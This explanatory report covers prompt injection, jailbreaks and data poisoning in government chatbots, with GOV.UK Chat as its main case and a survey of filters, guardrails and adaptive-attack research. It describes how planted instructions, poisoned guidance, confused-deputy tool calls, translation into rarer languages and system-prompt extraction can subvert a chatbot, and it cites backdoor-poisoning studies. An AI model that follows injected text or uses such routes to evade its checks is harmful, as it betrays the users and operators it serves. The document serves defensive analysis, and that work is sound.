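# Prompt injection and data poisoning in government chatbots, and limits on their database access

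## How public chatbots work and how they can be attacked

A government chatbot answers the public's questions about services such as benefits, tax or visas in ordinary conversation. Current chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and generate an answer from whatever text they receive. In a prompt injection attack, someone writes text that makes the model depart from the instructions of the organisation running the chatbot. Data poisoning means planting false or malicious text in the material a model learns from, or in the documents a chatbot consults when it answers.

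Governments are opening these assistants to more people and expanding what they can do. GOV.UK Chat, which reads only the UK government's published guidance, is opening to all users of the government's app, and its developers intend to experiment with agentic AI (models that carry out tasks through other software), according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In the United States, the Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026), a white paper for state and local bodies, says the threat of prompt injection to them is probably growing, partly because they have adopted AI so widely.

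### From question to answer

Suppose a parent asks a government chatbot, "Can I get help with childcare costs?" An LLM on its own would answer from its training data, which may predate the current rules or describe another country's. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant passages from a document store, called the knowledge base, and gives them to the model as the basis for its answer.

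Before the chatbot takes any questions, developers split the guidance into short passages. A separate embedding model then converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.

The parent's message first passes through a guardrail, a filter that can block a question or an answer. The filter may match patterns (a sixteen-digit number is probably a bank card number), or it may be a language model that sorts messages into acceptable and unacceptable. Some services add a router, which classifies the message as a greeting, a request for personal advice or a question worth a search.

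The system then searches by converting the question into numbers in the same way and picking out the passages whose numbers are closest, perhaps one on funded nursery hours and one on tax relief. The method is attractive because it can find pages that never use the parent's exact words. But closeness measures only how similar the topics are, not whether a passage is true or who wrote it, so designers have to deal with that separately by controlling what enters the knowledge base and ranking authoritative pages higher.

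Ordinary software then assembles the prompt. It typically starts with the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, such as to answer only from the guidance supplied), adds the passages and any earlier turns of the conversation, and ends with the parent's question. The programmer may have kept these parts in separate fields, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens (words and word fragments) and produces an answer one token at a time. A second guardrail, often using another LLM, checks the draft. If the draft passes, the parent sees a short summary with links to the source pages, and the service stores the exchange as context for follow-up questions.

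If the parent asks what has happened to the claim she made last month, the guidance will not contain the answer. Developers can give the model a tool for such questions, which is a description of a function, such as one that returns the status of a claim. The model then produces a tool call, a short structured request that names the function and fills in its inputs. Software outside the model runs the function and appends the result to the prompt, and the model uses the longer prompt to write its reply.

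In this example, the software looks up the claim, and the model never accesses the database directly. If the software takes the claim number from the parent's signed-in session, the model can't request a neighbour's claim. But when the model fills in the number from the conversation, anyone who can influence the conversation can also influence which claim the software looks up.

### Where an attacker can get in

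NIST (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by what the attacker has to control: access to the system as a user, the outside resources the model takes in while running, the training data, or the model itself. An attacker who doesn't control the model can enter the childcare service in five places.

| Entry point | What the attacker needs | In the childcare service |
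|---|---|---|
| The user's message | Access to the chat window | Anyone with a phone |
| Retrieved text | A way to write into a source that feeds the knowledge base | An editor's account, or a page open to public comments |
| Training data | A way to place text where model developers collect it | A website that the developer's crawler visits |
| A tool's result | A way to write into a field that a lookup later returns | A free-text note that a nursery attaches to a claim |
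| The stored conversation | A way to get text into earlier turns | A pasted document whose text returns in every later prompt |

Stored conversations deserve more attention than they usually get, because services keep them for longer than one session. The *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, for instance, describes a history that lets people continue a conversation over several sessions. Text injected in one session can therefore still be in the prompt days later.

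Direct prompt injection is text typed by the user that makes the model depart from the operator's instructions. A jailbreak is an attempt to make the model produce content that its rules forbid. NIST treats jailbreaks as one kind of direct attack, but the aims of the two can differ. Getting the childcare assistant to produce abuse is a jailbreak, while getting it to issue a tool call that its operator ruled out is prompt injection and may involve no objectionable text. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) acknowledges that no model is immune to jailbreaks, but says a typical user is very unlikely to see harmful output because producing it takes deliberate effort.

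That reassurance doesn't apply to indirect prompt injection, where the attacker and the person reading the answer are different people. The instructions sit in a document, web page or record that the model reads while doing its task, so the attacker never needs to open the chatbot. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) described this class of attack and demonstrated it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing chat. NIST notes that the victim is in many cases the primary user, who asked an innocent question.

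Indirect injection works only if the planted text reaches the prompt. In a RAG system, this means the search must select that text for a question somebody really asks. According to *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), many earlier evaluations skipped this step and measured only what happened after retrieval, so their success rates overstate the danger to a system with a well-kept knowledge base. Retrieval is a much lower barrier where outsiders can write to the source directly. The same paper cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability through which one malicious email could extract sensitive data from an assistant without any direct interaction with the user. A chatbot that reads claimants' letters and uploaded forms is closer to this case than one confined to official guidance.

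Data poisoning comes in two forms that work very differently in practice. Poisoning of training data happens long before a government buys the model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of malicious documents needed to install a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) stayed roughly constant as models and datasets grew. The size of a training collection therefore gives less protection than researchers had thought when they assumed that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the text. Applying this result to the largest commercial models is an extrapolation, and a department that rents a model can do little to check its training data.

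Poisoning of the knowledge base is more directly relevant to government chatbots. An attacker could plant a passage with the wrong income limit for childcare support, which the search then retrieves and the model repeats. NIST classifies this as indirect prompt injection, but defending against it is very different from defending against planted instructions, because a false statement contains no instructions for a filter to detect. The model is also doing what its operator asked when it repeats the statement.

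### What an attack can achieve

The same injected sentence can embarrass one service and cause a data breach in another, depending on what the chatbot is authorized to do. Three designs cover most of the range of permissions: a chatbot that only answers from guidance, one that also reads personal records, and one that can change those records.

| Attack | Only answers | Reads records | Changes records |
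|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | Off-topic or false text, shown to the attacker; exposure of the system prompt | Disclosure of other people's records, where the lookup is not tied to the signed-in user | Unauthorised changes, such as new bank details on a claim |
| Jailbreak | Offensive or dangerous content under a government name | The same, possibly with personal details in it | The same; the added danger comes from injection |
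| Indirect injection | Wrong advice or a fraudulent link, shown to an innocent user | The user's own details sent to a third party | A change to the user's record that she never requested |
| Data poisoning | The same wrong rule for everyone who asks | A wrong reading of a person's entitlement | A wrong change on the strength of a false rule |

There is little to steal from an answer-only chatbot. The main exception is the system prompt, which operators should assume users can read. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. The serious harm from this design is bad advice. A parent wrongly told that she is ineligible may never apply, and operators will find no sign of an intrusion in the logs.

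Once a chatbot can read records, confidentiality depends on what enters the prompt. NIST observes that when database rows are placed in the prompt for the model to summarise, a user can obtain them verbatim by asking. An attacker who is also the user can read the data in the chat window. A third party needs another way to get the data out, such as a web request that sends it to a server the attacker controls. Designers can block many of these routes with ordinary software, so the indirect version of this attack is more preventable than the table may suggest. If the chatbot also has write access, an attacker's changes remain after the conversation ends. For example, if the attacker changes the bank account on a record, later payments go to the new account.

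The failures in the two right-hand columns are examples of what computer security has long called the confused deputy problem, in which a program is tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Suppose the childcare chatbot connects to the claims database through an account that can read every claim, because it has to serve every claimant. A user with no right to see his neighbour's claim gets the model to request it. The database returns the record because the chatbot's account has permission to read it, so the attack succeeds without a stolen password and with every component working as specified.

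### Why the model has no enforced boundary

Developers tell the model which parts of the prompt to obey by labelling the operator's text, the user's text and tool results, and by training the model to give these different weight. But the labels are more tokens in the same sequence. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) notes that sources with different levels of trust pass through the same layers of the model, and that the architecture has no hard barrier between instructions and data.

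How well do models keep the two apart in practice? Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a measure. Take a task *s*, some data *d* and a short probe *x*, which is a question or command unrelated to the task. Run the model *g* once with the probe among the instructions and once with it among the data, and compare the two distributions of outputs:

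sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

Here D measures dissimilarity, and E averages over many examples. A model that only joined its two inputs would behave the same way in both cases and score zero.

Computing this directly is impractical, so the researchers used a proxy. In one test item, the model must judge the sentiment of a business text that contains an unrelated request for the name of a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has carried out the request instead of analysing it. The proxy is the share of cases in which the model answers such a request when it is in the instructions but not when it is in the data.

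On 9,160 such items, nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. Better prompt wording raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%, but GPT-4 had helped to generate the test items and still obeyed hundreds of probes. The wording did not help one of Google's Gemma models. Further training raised the average for the seven open models to 95.5%, but the share of probes they answered when properly instructed fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. These models are now old and the probes were innocent questions, not attacks, so the scores measure a tendency and cannot serve as an attack success rate for a current service.

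The more recent *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) suggests a mechanism. The researchers trained classifiers on models' internal activations to detect which role (such as user or tool result) the model assigns to each piece of text. Style affected the assigned role more than the label did, so text that sounded like a user's message registered as one even inside a tool result. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks' success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. In a related test, familiar injections failed almost completely on all but one of the models, while a variant that imitated a more trusted kind of text succeeded 56–70% of the time. This fits the researchers' view that current defences work largely by recognising known attacks. A low success rate for known attacks is therefore weak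 evidence that new ones will fail.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, go further and argue that perfect prevention inside such a model is impossible. Part of their proof concerns the best possible guess about whether a given internal representation came from trusted or untrusted text. With both sources equally likely, the lowest achievable error is

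P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two sets of representations never overlap and 0 if they have the same distribution. Any overlap leaves some error. At the input, overlap is certain, because a word like "you" gets the same numbers whoever wrote it. Deeper in the model, where context has altered those numbers, Pant and colleagues assume overlap instead of proving it, though they state that their main impossibility result does not require the assumption.

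The theorem concerns only error-free performance. At a total variation distance (TV) of 0.98, the error is 1%, which many applications could tolerate, although an attacker who can keep trying may only need to succeed once. The paper is a preprint by three independent researchers, so its result warrants caution. Its most practical part may be the list of systems the theorem does not cover, including those in which software outside the model decides whether to allow a tool call.

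Even a perfect boundary would not stop every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can still steer an agent that obeys no outside instructions, for example by supplying a wrong value for a tool call. The poisoned income limit is an example of this.

### The NCSC's comparison with SQL injection

SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into an ordinary field, such as a search box, and a carelessly written program passes it to the database as part of a command.

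The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* on 8 December 2025. In it, David C accepts that the two attacks look alike. In his example, a recruitment system asks an LLM to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it. The data becomes a command, as in SQL injection.

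He objects that the fix for SQL injection does not carry over to LLMs. A database engine distinguishes commands from values, so programmers can use parameterised queries, in which the program fixes the command beforehand and leaves a slot for the user's text. The engine can never interpret text in that slot as a command, which removes the underlying fault. An LLM has no equivalent slot, because internally "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to favour instructions, marking the data and scanning for attacks all try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks. He therefore concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. CyberScoop's headline, *UK cyber agency warns LLMs will always be vulnerable to prompt injection*, is more certain than the post itself, which says only that this is very possible.

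NIST's taxonomy describes the flaw as similar to the one behind SQL injection. Although this seems to contradict David C, the two agencies agree that the cause is a shared channel for data and instructions. David C worries that web developers who hear the comparison will expect a similar fix to exist, and the evidence from Zverev and colleagues and from Ye and colleagues supports him on this narrower point. His argument is about LLMs as they are now built and would not apply to an architecture that really did keep data and instructions apart.

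He proposes the confused deputy as a better comparison. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, typically by making it check whose request it is serving, but he calls an LLM "inherently confusable" because it cannot reliably tell who each sentence in its prompt comes from. Designers should therefore assess a chatbot with tools as though an attacker controlled those tools directly, and should constrain the tools with conventional software. He writes that a service that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of an LLM.

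The history he gives of SQL injection is not encouraging either, because it took a decade of breaches for a clean fix to become normal practice.

### What is different about government

Many public services have to answer people who have not identified themselves. NIST lists checking identities and banning abusive users among the measures that make monitoring more effective, and an anonymous service can do much less of either. Some government chatbots are not anonymous. Users of GOV.UK Chat, for example, sign in through the app. Signing in helps against people who type attacks into the chat window, but not against those who plant text in a source the chatbot uses. It also links stored conversations to individuals, so an intruder who reached them would learn more.

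An answer from a government service also carries official authority. The Public Sector Network commentary *AI is exposing the organisation* argues that the clearer and more personal a reply is, the more reasonable it is for readers to assume that someone has already interpreted the rules for their case, even if the reply links to the original guidance. The commentary is opinion and includes no measurements. If it is right, a poisoned answer does more harm on an official site than the same words would on a forum, and a disclaimer will not remove the difference.

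A parent claiming childcare support must give the government department her income, address and children's details. Unlike a customer who distrusts a shop's chatbot, she cannot go elsewhere or withdraw her details if the department connects a language model to the database. Her consent therefore cannot do much to justify the risk, and the department must show that the access is necessary.

Language is the easiest of these differences to overlook. Public services answer people in many languages, but safety training covers some far better than others. NIST lists translating a request into a less common language as a known way around that training. The model can still process the request, but it falls outside the examples used to train the model to refuse. The same weakness may affect any guardrail built on a language model. A council that has tested its filter only in English does not know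 how well it works in Somali or Polish.

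## GOV.UK Chat: a chatbot that reads only published guidance

GOV.UK Chat runs inside the UK government's mobile app and answers questions using guidance from the GOV.UK website. It can't look up personal records or act on the user's behalf. The Government Digital Service, which builds it, has published much of the code and explained many of its design decisions, so outsiders can follow a question through most of the system.

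GOV.UK Chat has gone through several versions, with changes to both the model and the safeguards. An early version built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 went to 1,000 invited users, according to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Two public pilots followed, with results published in the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). By October 2025 the team had moved from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's Claude, according to a government answer to the House of Lords republished in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). The team quietly released the chatbot to app users in March 2026 and announced the official launch on 14 May in the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

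| Version | Who could use it | Model supplier | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 2023 | 1,000 invited users | OpenAI | Survey of 157 users |
| Web pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 recruited users | Probably OpenAI | 23,838 questions |
| App pilot, October 2025 | 641 test users | Anthropic | 2,670 questions in four weeks |
| Release in the app, from 26 March 2026 | Any signed-in app user | Anthropic | Over 15,000 questions from over 7,800 people by mid-May |

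The Government Digital Service's transparency record of 7 October 2025 gives the fullest technical description of GOV.UK Chat, but it covers the version in the app pilot, so some details may no longer apply to the live service.

The potential audience is now much larger. The app had 563,000 registered users in launch week, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, and any of them can opt in to the chatbot. They need a GOV.UK One Login account, but *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), a review by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, notes that this requires only an email address and password, with no identity check. If the team blocks an abusive user, that person could probably return with another email address.

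### What the chatbot can read

GOV.UK holds more than 700,000 pages, and some contain personal data that departments publish for legal reasons. Before anything enters the chatbot's knowledge base, software removes whole documents whose metadata (such as the document type) suggests they contain personal data. It also removes content that the team considers unsuitable for a chatbot. According to the Government Digital Service, this left about 100,000 pages in October 2025. The software splits these at their headings into roughly 700,000 chunks, about seven per page. The May 2026 launch announcement refers to 80,000 pages of guidance. The total changes daily, but the team has not explained the difference.

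Filtering by metadata is simple and predictable, but it checks only a page's type, not its text. Personal details on a page of a permitted type can get through, so the Government Digital Service promises in its privacy notice only to reduce the likelihood of this. The filter also doesn't stop false statements or planted instructions, which could appear on a page of any type.

The chatbot's main protection against planted text is the way it receives pages. When an editor in a department publishes or changes a page, the government's publishing system sends a structured copy to a message queue. The chatbot's software reads the queue and updates its search index. The chatbot doesn't search the wider web and, according to its privacy notice, doesn't use official sites outside GOV.UK either, such as the Office for National Statistics site. An attacker therefore can't get text into the knowledge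 base by putting up a website, and would need to compromise an editor's account or persuade an editor to publish something false.

This requirement is demanding, but many departments publish on GOV.UK, and the chatbot combines their material. *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), from the Government Digital Service, gives an example of a single answer that draws on guidance from the tax authority, the benefits department and the education department. A false passage from one publisher could therefore appear alongside accurate guidance from another, in a combined text that no editor would have approved. Experiments on poisoned knowledge bases have found that an attacker needs only a few such passages.

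The update route is also fast. According to the Government Digital Service's *Pilot Technical Architecture* (2024), the team chose the message queue over a daily import from a data warehouse because the queue delivers changes almost at once, while the warehouse could be days out of date. A false page would therefore reach the chatbot within moments, as would the correction once somebody noticed.

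### How a question passes through the system

The first check looks for common formats of personal data, such as phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. In the October 2025 version, the software rejects a question after a single match, tells the user why and doesn't store the text. A name or a medical condition has no fixed format, so a question such as "My husband has dementia, can he still drive?" would pass. The Government Digital Service acknowledges in the transparency record that some personal data may reach the model, and it relies on a later guardrail to keep that data out of the answer. The launch announcement omits this caveat and states that the system filters out any personal information users provide.

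A second check looks for attacks. The software sends the user's question to a language model to test whether it is a jailbreak attempt, and the model returns a pass or a fail, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, last updated in April 2026. Another example in the documentation of what an input guardrail might look for is an attempt to expose the chatbot's own prompts.

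The question then reaches the router, which the Government Digital Service built with tool calling. The "tools" are only ways of responding, such as declining to give advice, and the model picks one from a list that developers fixed in advance. A successful attack on the router could therefore produce the wrong kind of reply, but it could not add a tool to the list.

When a question needs a search, the software ranks the chunks it finds by document type and by how closely their meaning matches the question. It passes each chunk to the model in a structured format, along with the page's description and headings. This structure makes the input easier to interpret but doesn't enforce a boundary between instructions and data.

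The output guardrail is another call to a language model. It checks the draft answer against several rules, including rules on personal data, advice on illegal acts and political rhetoric, and returns the numbers of any rules the draft breaks.

The Government Digital Service's decision note *Output guardrails* (July 2024) gives the reasons for adding this last check. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, had exposed problems that the developers did not believe they could fix by rewording the prompt. They considered a separate model call for each rule, one call covering all the rules, and a model trained for the purpose. Separate calls would have been more transparent and flexible, but slower and more expensive. The team chose a single call to OpenAI's GPT-4o, partly to meet the pilot's deadline, and accepted that a complex prompt might make the check less reliable.

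The same note described missed violations as acceptable "in a closed pilot" and focused more on false alarms, which would make the chatbot less useful. That reasoning no longer applies now that anyone with the app can use the service. The team has had more than two years since then to improve the guardrail. The current documentation describes a check that still handles several rules together, but gives no figure for how often the check misses a bad answer.

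Like the chatbot they protect, both guardrails are language models that read text an attacker may have influenced, so a message written to confuse the chatbot may confuse them too. Direct tests are needed to measure how well such filters work when attackers adapt to them.

UK government policy is to publish new source code, but the Government Digital Service's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that the team released the program logic and kept the prompts private because its jailbreak tests had shown that seeing them would give an attacker a significant advantage. The prompts also contain inflammatory examples of what the chatbot must not write. Keeping them private is sensible, but the research cited by NIST showed that users can often extract a system prompt through conversation, so the team can't rely on the prompts staying secret.

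### What the design rules out

GOV.UK Chat has no connection to the childcare claims database, so if the parent from the earlier example asks what has happened to her claim, no wording will make the chatbot return her record or her neighbour's. According to the Government Digital Service's privacy notice, it can't access other departments' services or any personal data that people give when using them, such as when applying for a passport. It also can't submit a form or change a bank account.

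These limits remove the confused deputy problem, because the model has no authority over case records for an attacker to exploit. They also hold whatever the model outputs, so an attacker who got past the jailbreak check, the system prompt and the output guardrail would obtain only text in a chat window. The limits are therefore a much firmer protection than any of the filters, which have to recognise an attack to stop it.

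Reading only published guidance limits what the service can offer. The Government Digital Service found that some pilot participants wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information, and the team hopes eventually to hand users over to departmental staff within the same interface. The team is also experimenting with agents that act for the user, which would bring back the risks the present design avoids.

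### What can still go wrong

Wrong answers are the most likely harm, and they don't require an attacker. In launch week Dan Neidle, founder of the think tank Tax Policy Associates, asked whether a pay rise from £99,000 to £100,000 would affect his tax-free childcare. According to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*, the chatbot replied that the scheme had no upper income limit. In fact parents lose eligibility at £100,000. Someone trying to poison the childcare guidance could have planted the same false claim, but nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with the service.

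LITRG found similar mistakes. In May 2026 it asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, and the chatbot wrongly answered that none would be due. The chatbot answered a question about winter fuel payments with a confident "No", which was correct only if the person had no income besides a pension. The reply then suggested checking total income, but a reader might have stopped at the first line. The chatbot did well on a question about savings interest and tax returns.

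The Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat is 90% accurate across all topics. It counts an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published content, and it attributes many of the failures to answers that covered only part of the question, so the other 10% are not all false. LITRG's results suggested lower accuracy on tax, though from a much smaller sample. Ordinary errors matter for security because they make an attack harder to notice. If a poisoned page led the chatbot to give a wrong income limit, staff reading the answer would at first have no reason to suspect anything other than an ordinary mistake.

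Users bear most of the consequences of acting on a wrong answer. Which?, a UK consumer organisation, explains that a taxpayer must still pay the tax due and may face a penalty. Incorrect advice binds the tax authority only in narrow circumstances, and Which? thinks a chatbot error is unlikely to qualify because the app repeatedly tells users to check the linked guidance. But in the first experiment, the Government Digital Service found that some users dismissed the risk of inaccuracy because they trusted the GOV.UK name. The app now warns users of this risk in its introductory screens and links every answer to its sources.

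If a user manipulates the chatbot into giving an offensive answer and publishes a screenshot, the main harm is to the government's reputation. "Reputational safety" is one of the team's six evaluation criteria.

The stored conversations are the most sensitive data in the system. The October 2025 version of the software keeps each question, its answer and details of the model's responses in an encrypted database for 12 months. Authorised members of the AI team can read them through an administration system that logs access, and the team also analyses question data in Google's BigQuery. The Government Digital Service tells users in the privacy notice that clearing the history on their phone does not delete the copy on the server. The system groups each person's conversations using a code linked to their sign-in, but according to Which?, the government says it stores the conversations separately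 from One Login identities.

People ask government about debts, illnesses and immigration status, so a year of their questions could be revealing even without names. The published design gives the model no tool for searching this database, so a chat user can't get someone else's conversation by asking for it. An intruder would need a staff account or a flaw in the surrounding software, so protecting the database is a conventional security problem.

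The transparency record is unclear about one possible source of text in the model's prompt. In the output field, the Government Digital Service writes that the model generates answers from GOV.UK content and "previous question and answer examples", but the input field lists only user questions and chunks of GOV.UK content. The examples may be earlier turns of the same conversation, which the chatbot uses as context according to *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), or sample answers that staff wrote to show the model what a good reply looks like. In either case, one user could not affect another. But if the examples came from real conversations, a stranger's words could enter someone else's prompt without passing through the publishing system. The record describes a set of questions with ideal answers that the team uses only for evaluation, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

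### The 508 jailbreak attempts

The Government Digital Service reports that users tried to jailbreak the chatbot 508 times across the two public pilots, and that the guardrails prevented every attempt. The government made a similar claim about the app pilot alone in a March 2026 parliamentary answer, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Users asked 26,508 questions across both pilots, so if each attempt was one question, about 1.9% of questions were jailbreak attempts.

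How much does a run of 508 failures prove? Suppose that every attempt had the same probability *p* of succeeding, independently of the others. The probability that all 508 would fail is (1 − p)^508. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^508 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/508) ≈ 0.0059

If the true success rate had been above roughly 0.6%, at least one attack would therefore likely have succeeded in testing. That limit is good for a chatbot that can only produce text, but some attacks could still succeed. At a rate of 0.59%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 45% chance of at least one success.

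The calculation also assumes that the attempts were independent, but jailbreak attempts rarely are, because people copy prompts from the internet and one person may send many variations of the same idea. If the 508 attempts used only 100 distinct techniques, the same formula would give an upper bound of about 3%.

The attempts also may not represent the attacks that a live service will face. The team recruited the pilot users, and most of them presumably wanted help with a government service. A curious participant who tries a trick or two is a weaker test than a skilled attacker who uses each refusal to revise the next message. The figure covers only what users typed, so it is not evidence about instructions or false statements planted in the guidance.

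Another problem is that the figure pools both pilots. The web pilot supplied 90% of the questions and probably ran on OpenAI's models, while the app pilot and the live service use Claude. The team has not published separate counts for the two pilots. If attempts were equally common in both, only about 51 targeted the Claude version, and 51 failures in a row give an upper bound of about 5.7% on the success rate. Newer models and stronger guardrails may well have made the current version safer, but the pooled figure can't show this.

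The most serious problem is that a successful attack could go unnoticed. One that fooled both the jailbreak checker and the output guardrail would appear in the logs as an ordinary question with an ordinary answer. The team's post doesn't explain how it counted attempts. If it counted the questions that the checker flagged, it included only attempts the system had already caught, so the success rate would be zero even if other attacks had succeeded. The count could also be too high, since a checker sometimes flags innocent questions.

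Human review could have found some of the missed cases. In the web pilot, staff scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers, about 4.5% of the total. If they chose the pairs at random, they would probably have missed any given successful jailbreak. For the app pilot, they reviewed answers to 1,338 questions, about half of the total, but these questions were within the chatbot's scope, where jailbreak attempts are less likely. The Government Digital Service also describes automated monitoring that flags possible safety problems for people to examine. This can catch attacks that the guardrails miss, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes.

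The specialist tests support a more cautious view than the pilot figure. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI systems, assessed the chatbot's resistance to jailbreaks. The team also commissioned an IT Health Check, a security test completed in September 2025. In the transparency record, the Government Digital Service reports that both sets of testers found the chatbot resilient overall but warned that nobody could guarantee it would resist every attack. The record doesn't include the number of attacks or the techniques used, so readers can't calculate a success rate from these tests. AISI has relevant expertise, but it belongs to the same department as the Government Digital Service.

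Testers had earlier found some exploits in the first version, and the Government Digital Service acknowledged in November 2024 that its internal tests had produced jailbreaks. These results show that determined people could get through versions that the team had already designed with safety in mind. They do not show that the current service is weak, because the team strengthened the guardrails afterwards. LBC quotes the minister Ian Murray as saying that the chatbot had been "tested to essentially destruction", which goes further than the published evidence.

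GOV.UK Chat has had more use since its release, but the Government Digital Service has published no new figures on attacks. In May 2026 it wrote that performance matched the recent pilot but did not say how many people had tried to jailbreak the chatbot. Its *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), published in August, still calls the tool experimental and concentrates on the interface. If jailbreak attempts continued at the pilots' rate of 1.9%, the first 15,000 questions after the release would have included nearly 290. A count of actual attempts since the release, with an explanation of how staff looked for successful ones, would be more informative than the pilot total because it would cover the system now in use.

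### What the guardrails cost users

Guardrails sometimes block legitimate questions. A writer for Which? asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate, a lawful question on a subject that government guidance covers, but received only refusals. On the third attempt, the chatbot displayed a message that the response did not meet its content guidelines, possibly because it was unclear or amounted to professional advice. She rephrased the question, as the message suggested, and still got no answer.

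The team reports that the chatbot answers 88% of questions within its scope. The remaining 12% includes questions blocked by guardrails, ambiguous questions, and questions the guidance doesn't answer. The Government Digital Service added a way for the chatbot to ask users to clarify ambiguous questions. Loosening the guardrails might raise the answer rate further, but it would also let through more of the confident tax advice that the output check is meant to catch.

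The other drawback is the wait for an answer, which averaged 10.7 seconds in figures the team published in March 2026. The team attributes the delay to a trade-off between speed and accuracy in the newest models, and it doesn't report how much of the time the guardrails take. Users found the wait acceptable, but they were more satisfied when researchers simulated faster answers.

One remedy is streaming, where the user sees the beginning of an answer while the model is still writing the rest. Participants liked it in tests. But the output guardrail checks the finished draft before the user sees any of it. With streaming, the user might read an offensive or misleading opening before the answer failed the check. The software could check each sentence as it arrives, but whether a sentence misleads can depend on what follows. The "No" in the winter fuel answer was acceptable only with the qualification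 that followed. The Government Digital Service expects that redesigning the guardrails for streaming would take substantial work.

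## Filters under test: published defences and public-service chatbots

GOV.UK Chat uses pattern rules to spot personal data and language models to check both users' questions and its own draft answers. Other chatbots use the same methods, plus defences built into the main model's prompt or training. These defences stop many familiar attacks, but researchers got past nearly all of them by adapting their attacks to each one.

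### How the main filters work

Pattern rules can look for phrases from known attacks as well as for card numbers. Staff can read a rule and see exactly why it blocked a message. But a rule matches only characters, so it misses an attack that uses other words or another language.

A trained classifier is a model, usually small, that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into safe and unsafe. It can recognise reworded versions of familiar attacks but does worse on attacks unlike its training examples. It also often checks a passage without being given the user's request. An instruction to delete a file is suspicious in a page about childcare but normal in a computer manual, and a classifier given only that sentence can't distinguish the two cases.

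An operator can also use a second language model as a judge, as GOV.UK Chat does in its guardrails. The judge can take context into account, and staff can change its written rules without retraining. But the judge is itself open to injection, and if it checks each message separately, it may miss an attack that builds up over a conversation.

Marking leaves untrusted text in place and adds cues about how the main model should treat it. Spotlighting uses special delimiters to separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Software can apply the marks based on where the text came from, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack. The marks don't block anything, though, and the model may ignore them.

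Developers can train the main model to rank instructions by source, with the operator first, then the user, then anything the model retrieves. The model has the whole conversation in its prompt when it applies this ranking, and the operator doesn't need to run an extra check. But the model learns the ranking from examples, so an unfamiliar attack may still work.

### What small error rates mean in practice

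A filter can fail by missing an attack or by blocking an honest question. Suppose it catches 99% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of honest questions. A service receives 100,000 questions, and 1.9% of them are attacks, the share in GOV.UK Chat's pilots:

- Of 1,900 attacks, the filter misses 1%, or 19.
- Of 98,100 honest questions, it blocks 1%, or 981.

About a third of the 2,862 blocked messages therefore come from honest users. If only 0.1% of questions were attacks, the same filter would block 99 attacks and 999 honest questions, so staff reviewing the alerts would find about ten false alarms for every real attack.

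The 19 missed attacks might produce embarrassing replies if the chatbot can only answer questions, but they might produce 19 thefts if it can change bank details. The 99% figure holds only for attacks like those in the filter's test. If attackers found a method that the filter caught only 10% of the time, it would miss 1,710 of the 1,900 attacks.

### Twelve defences after the attackers adapted

A drop of that size is realistic. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argued that developers were testing their defences with fixed lists of known attacks or with weak automated attacks. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to break twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises to get around the defence.

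Three of the twelve defences modify the prompt: Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and RPO, which adds text optimised to prevent jailbreaks. Three more, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model to resist attacks. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors that flag suspicious text.

The last two rely on a test hidden from the attacker. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of injection. MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless one the second time. If the agent makes the same tool calls anyway, MELON attributes them to instructions in the text the agent read.

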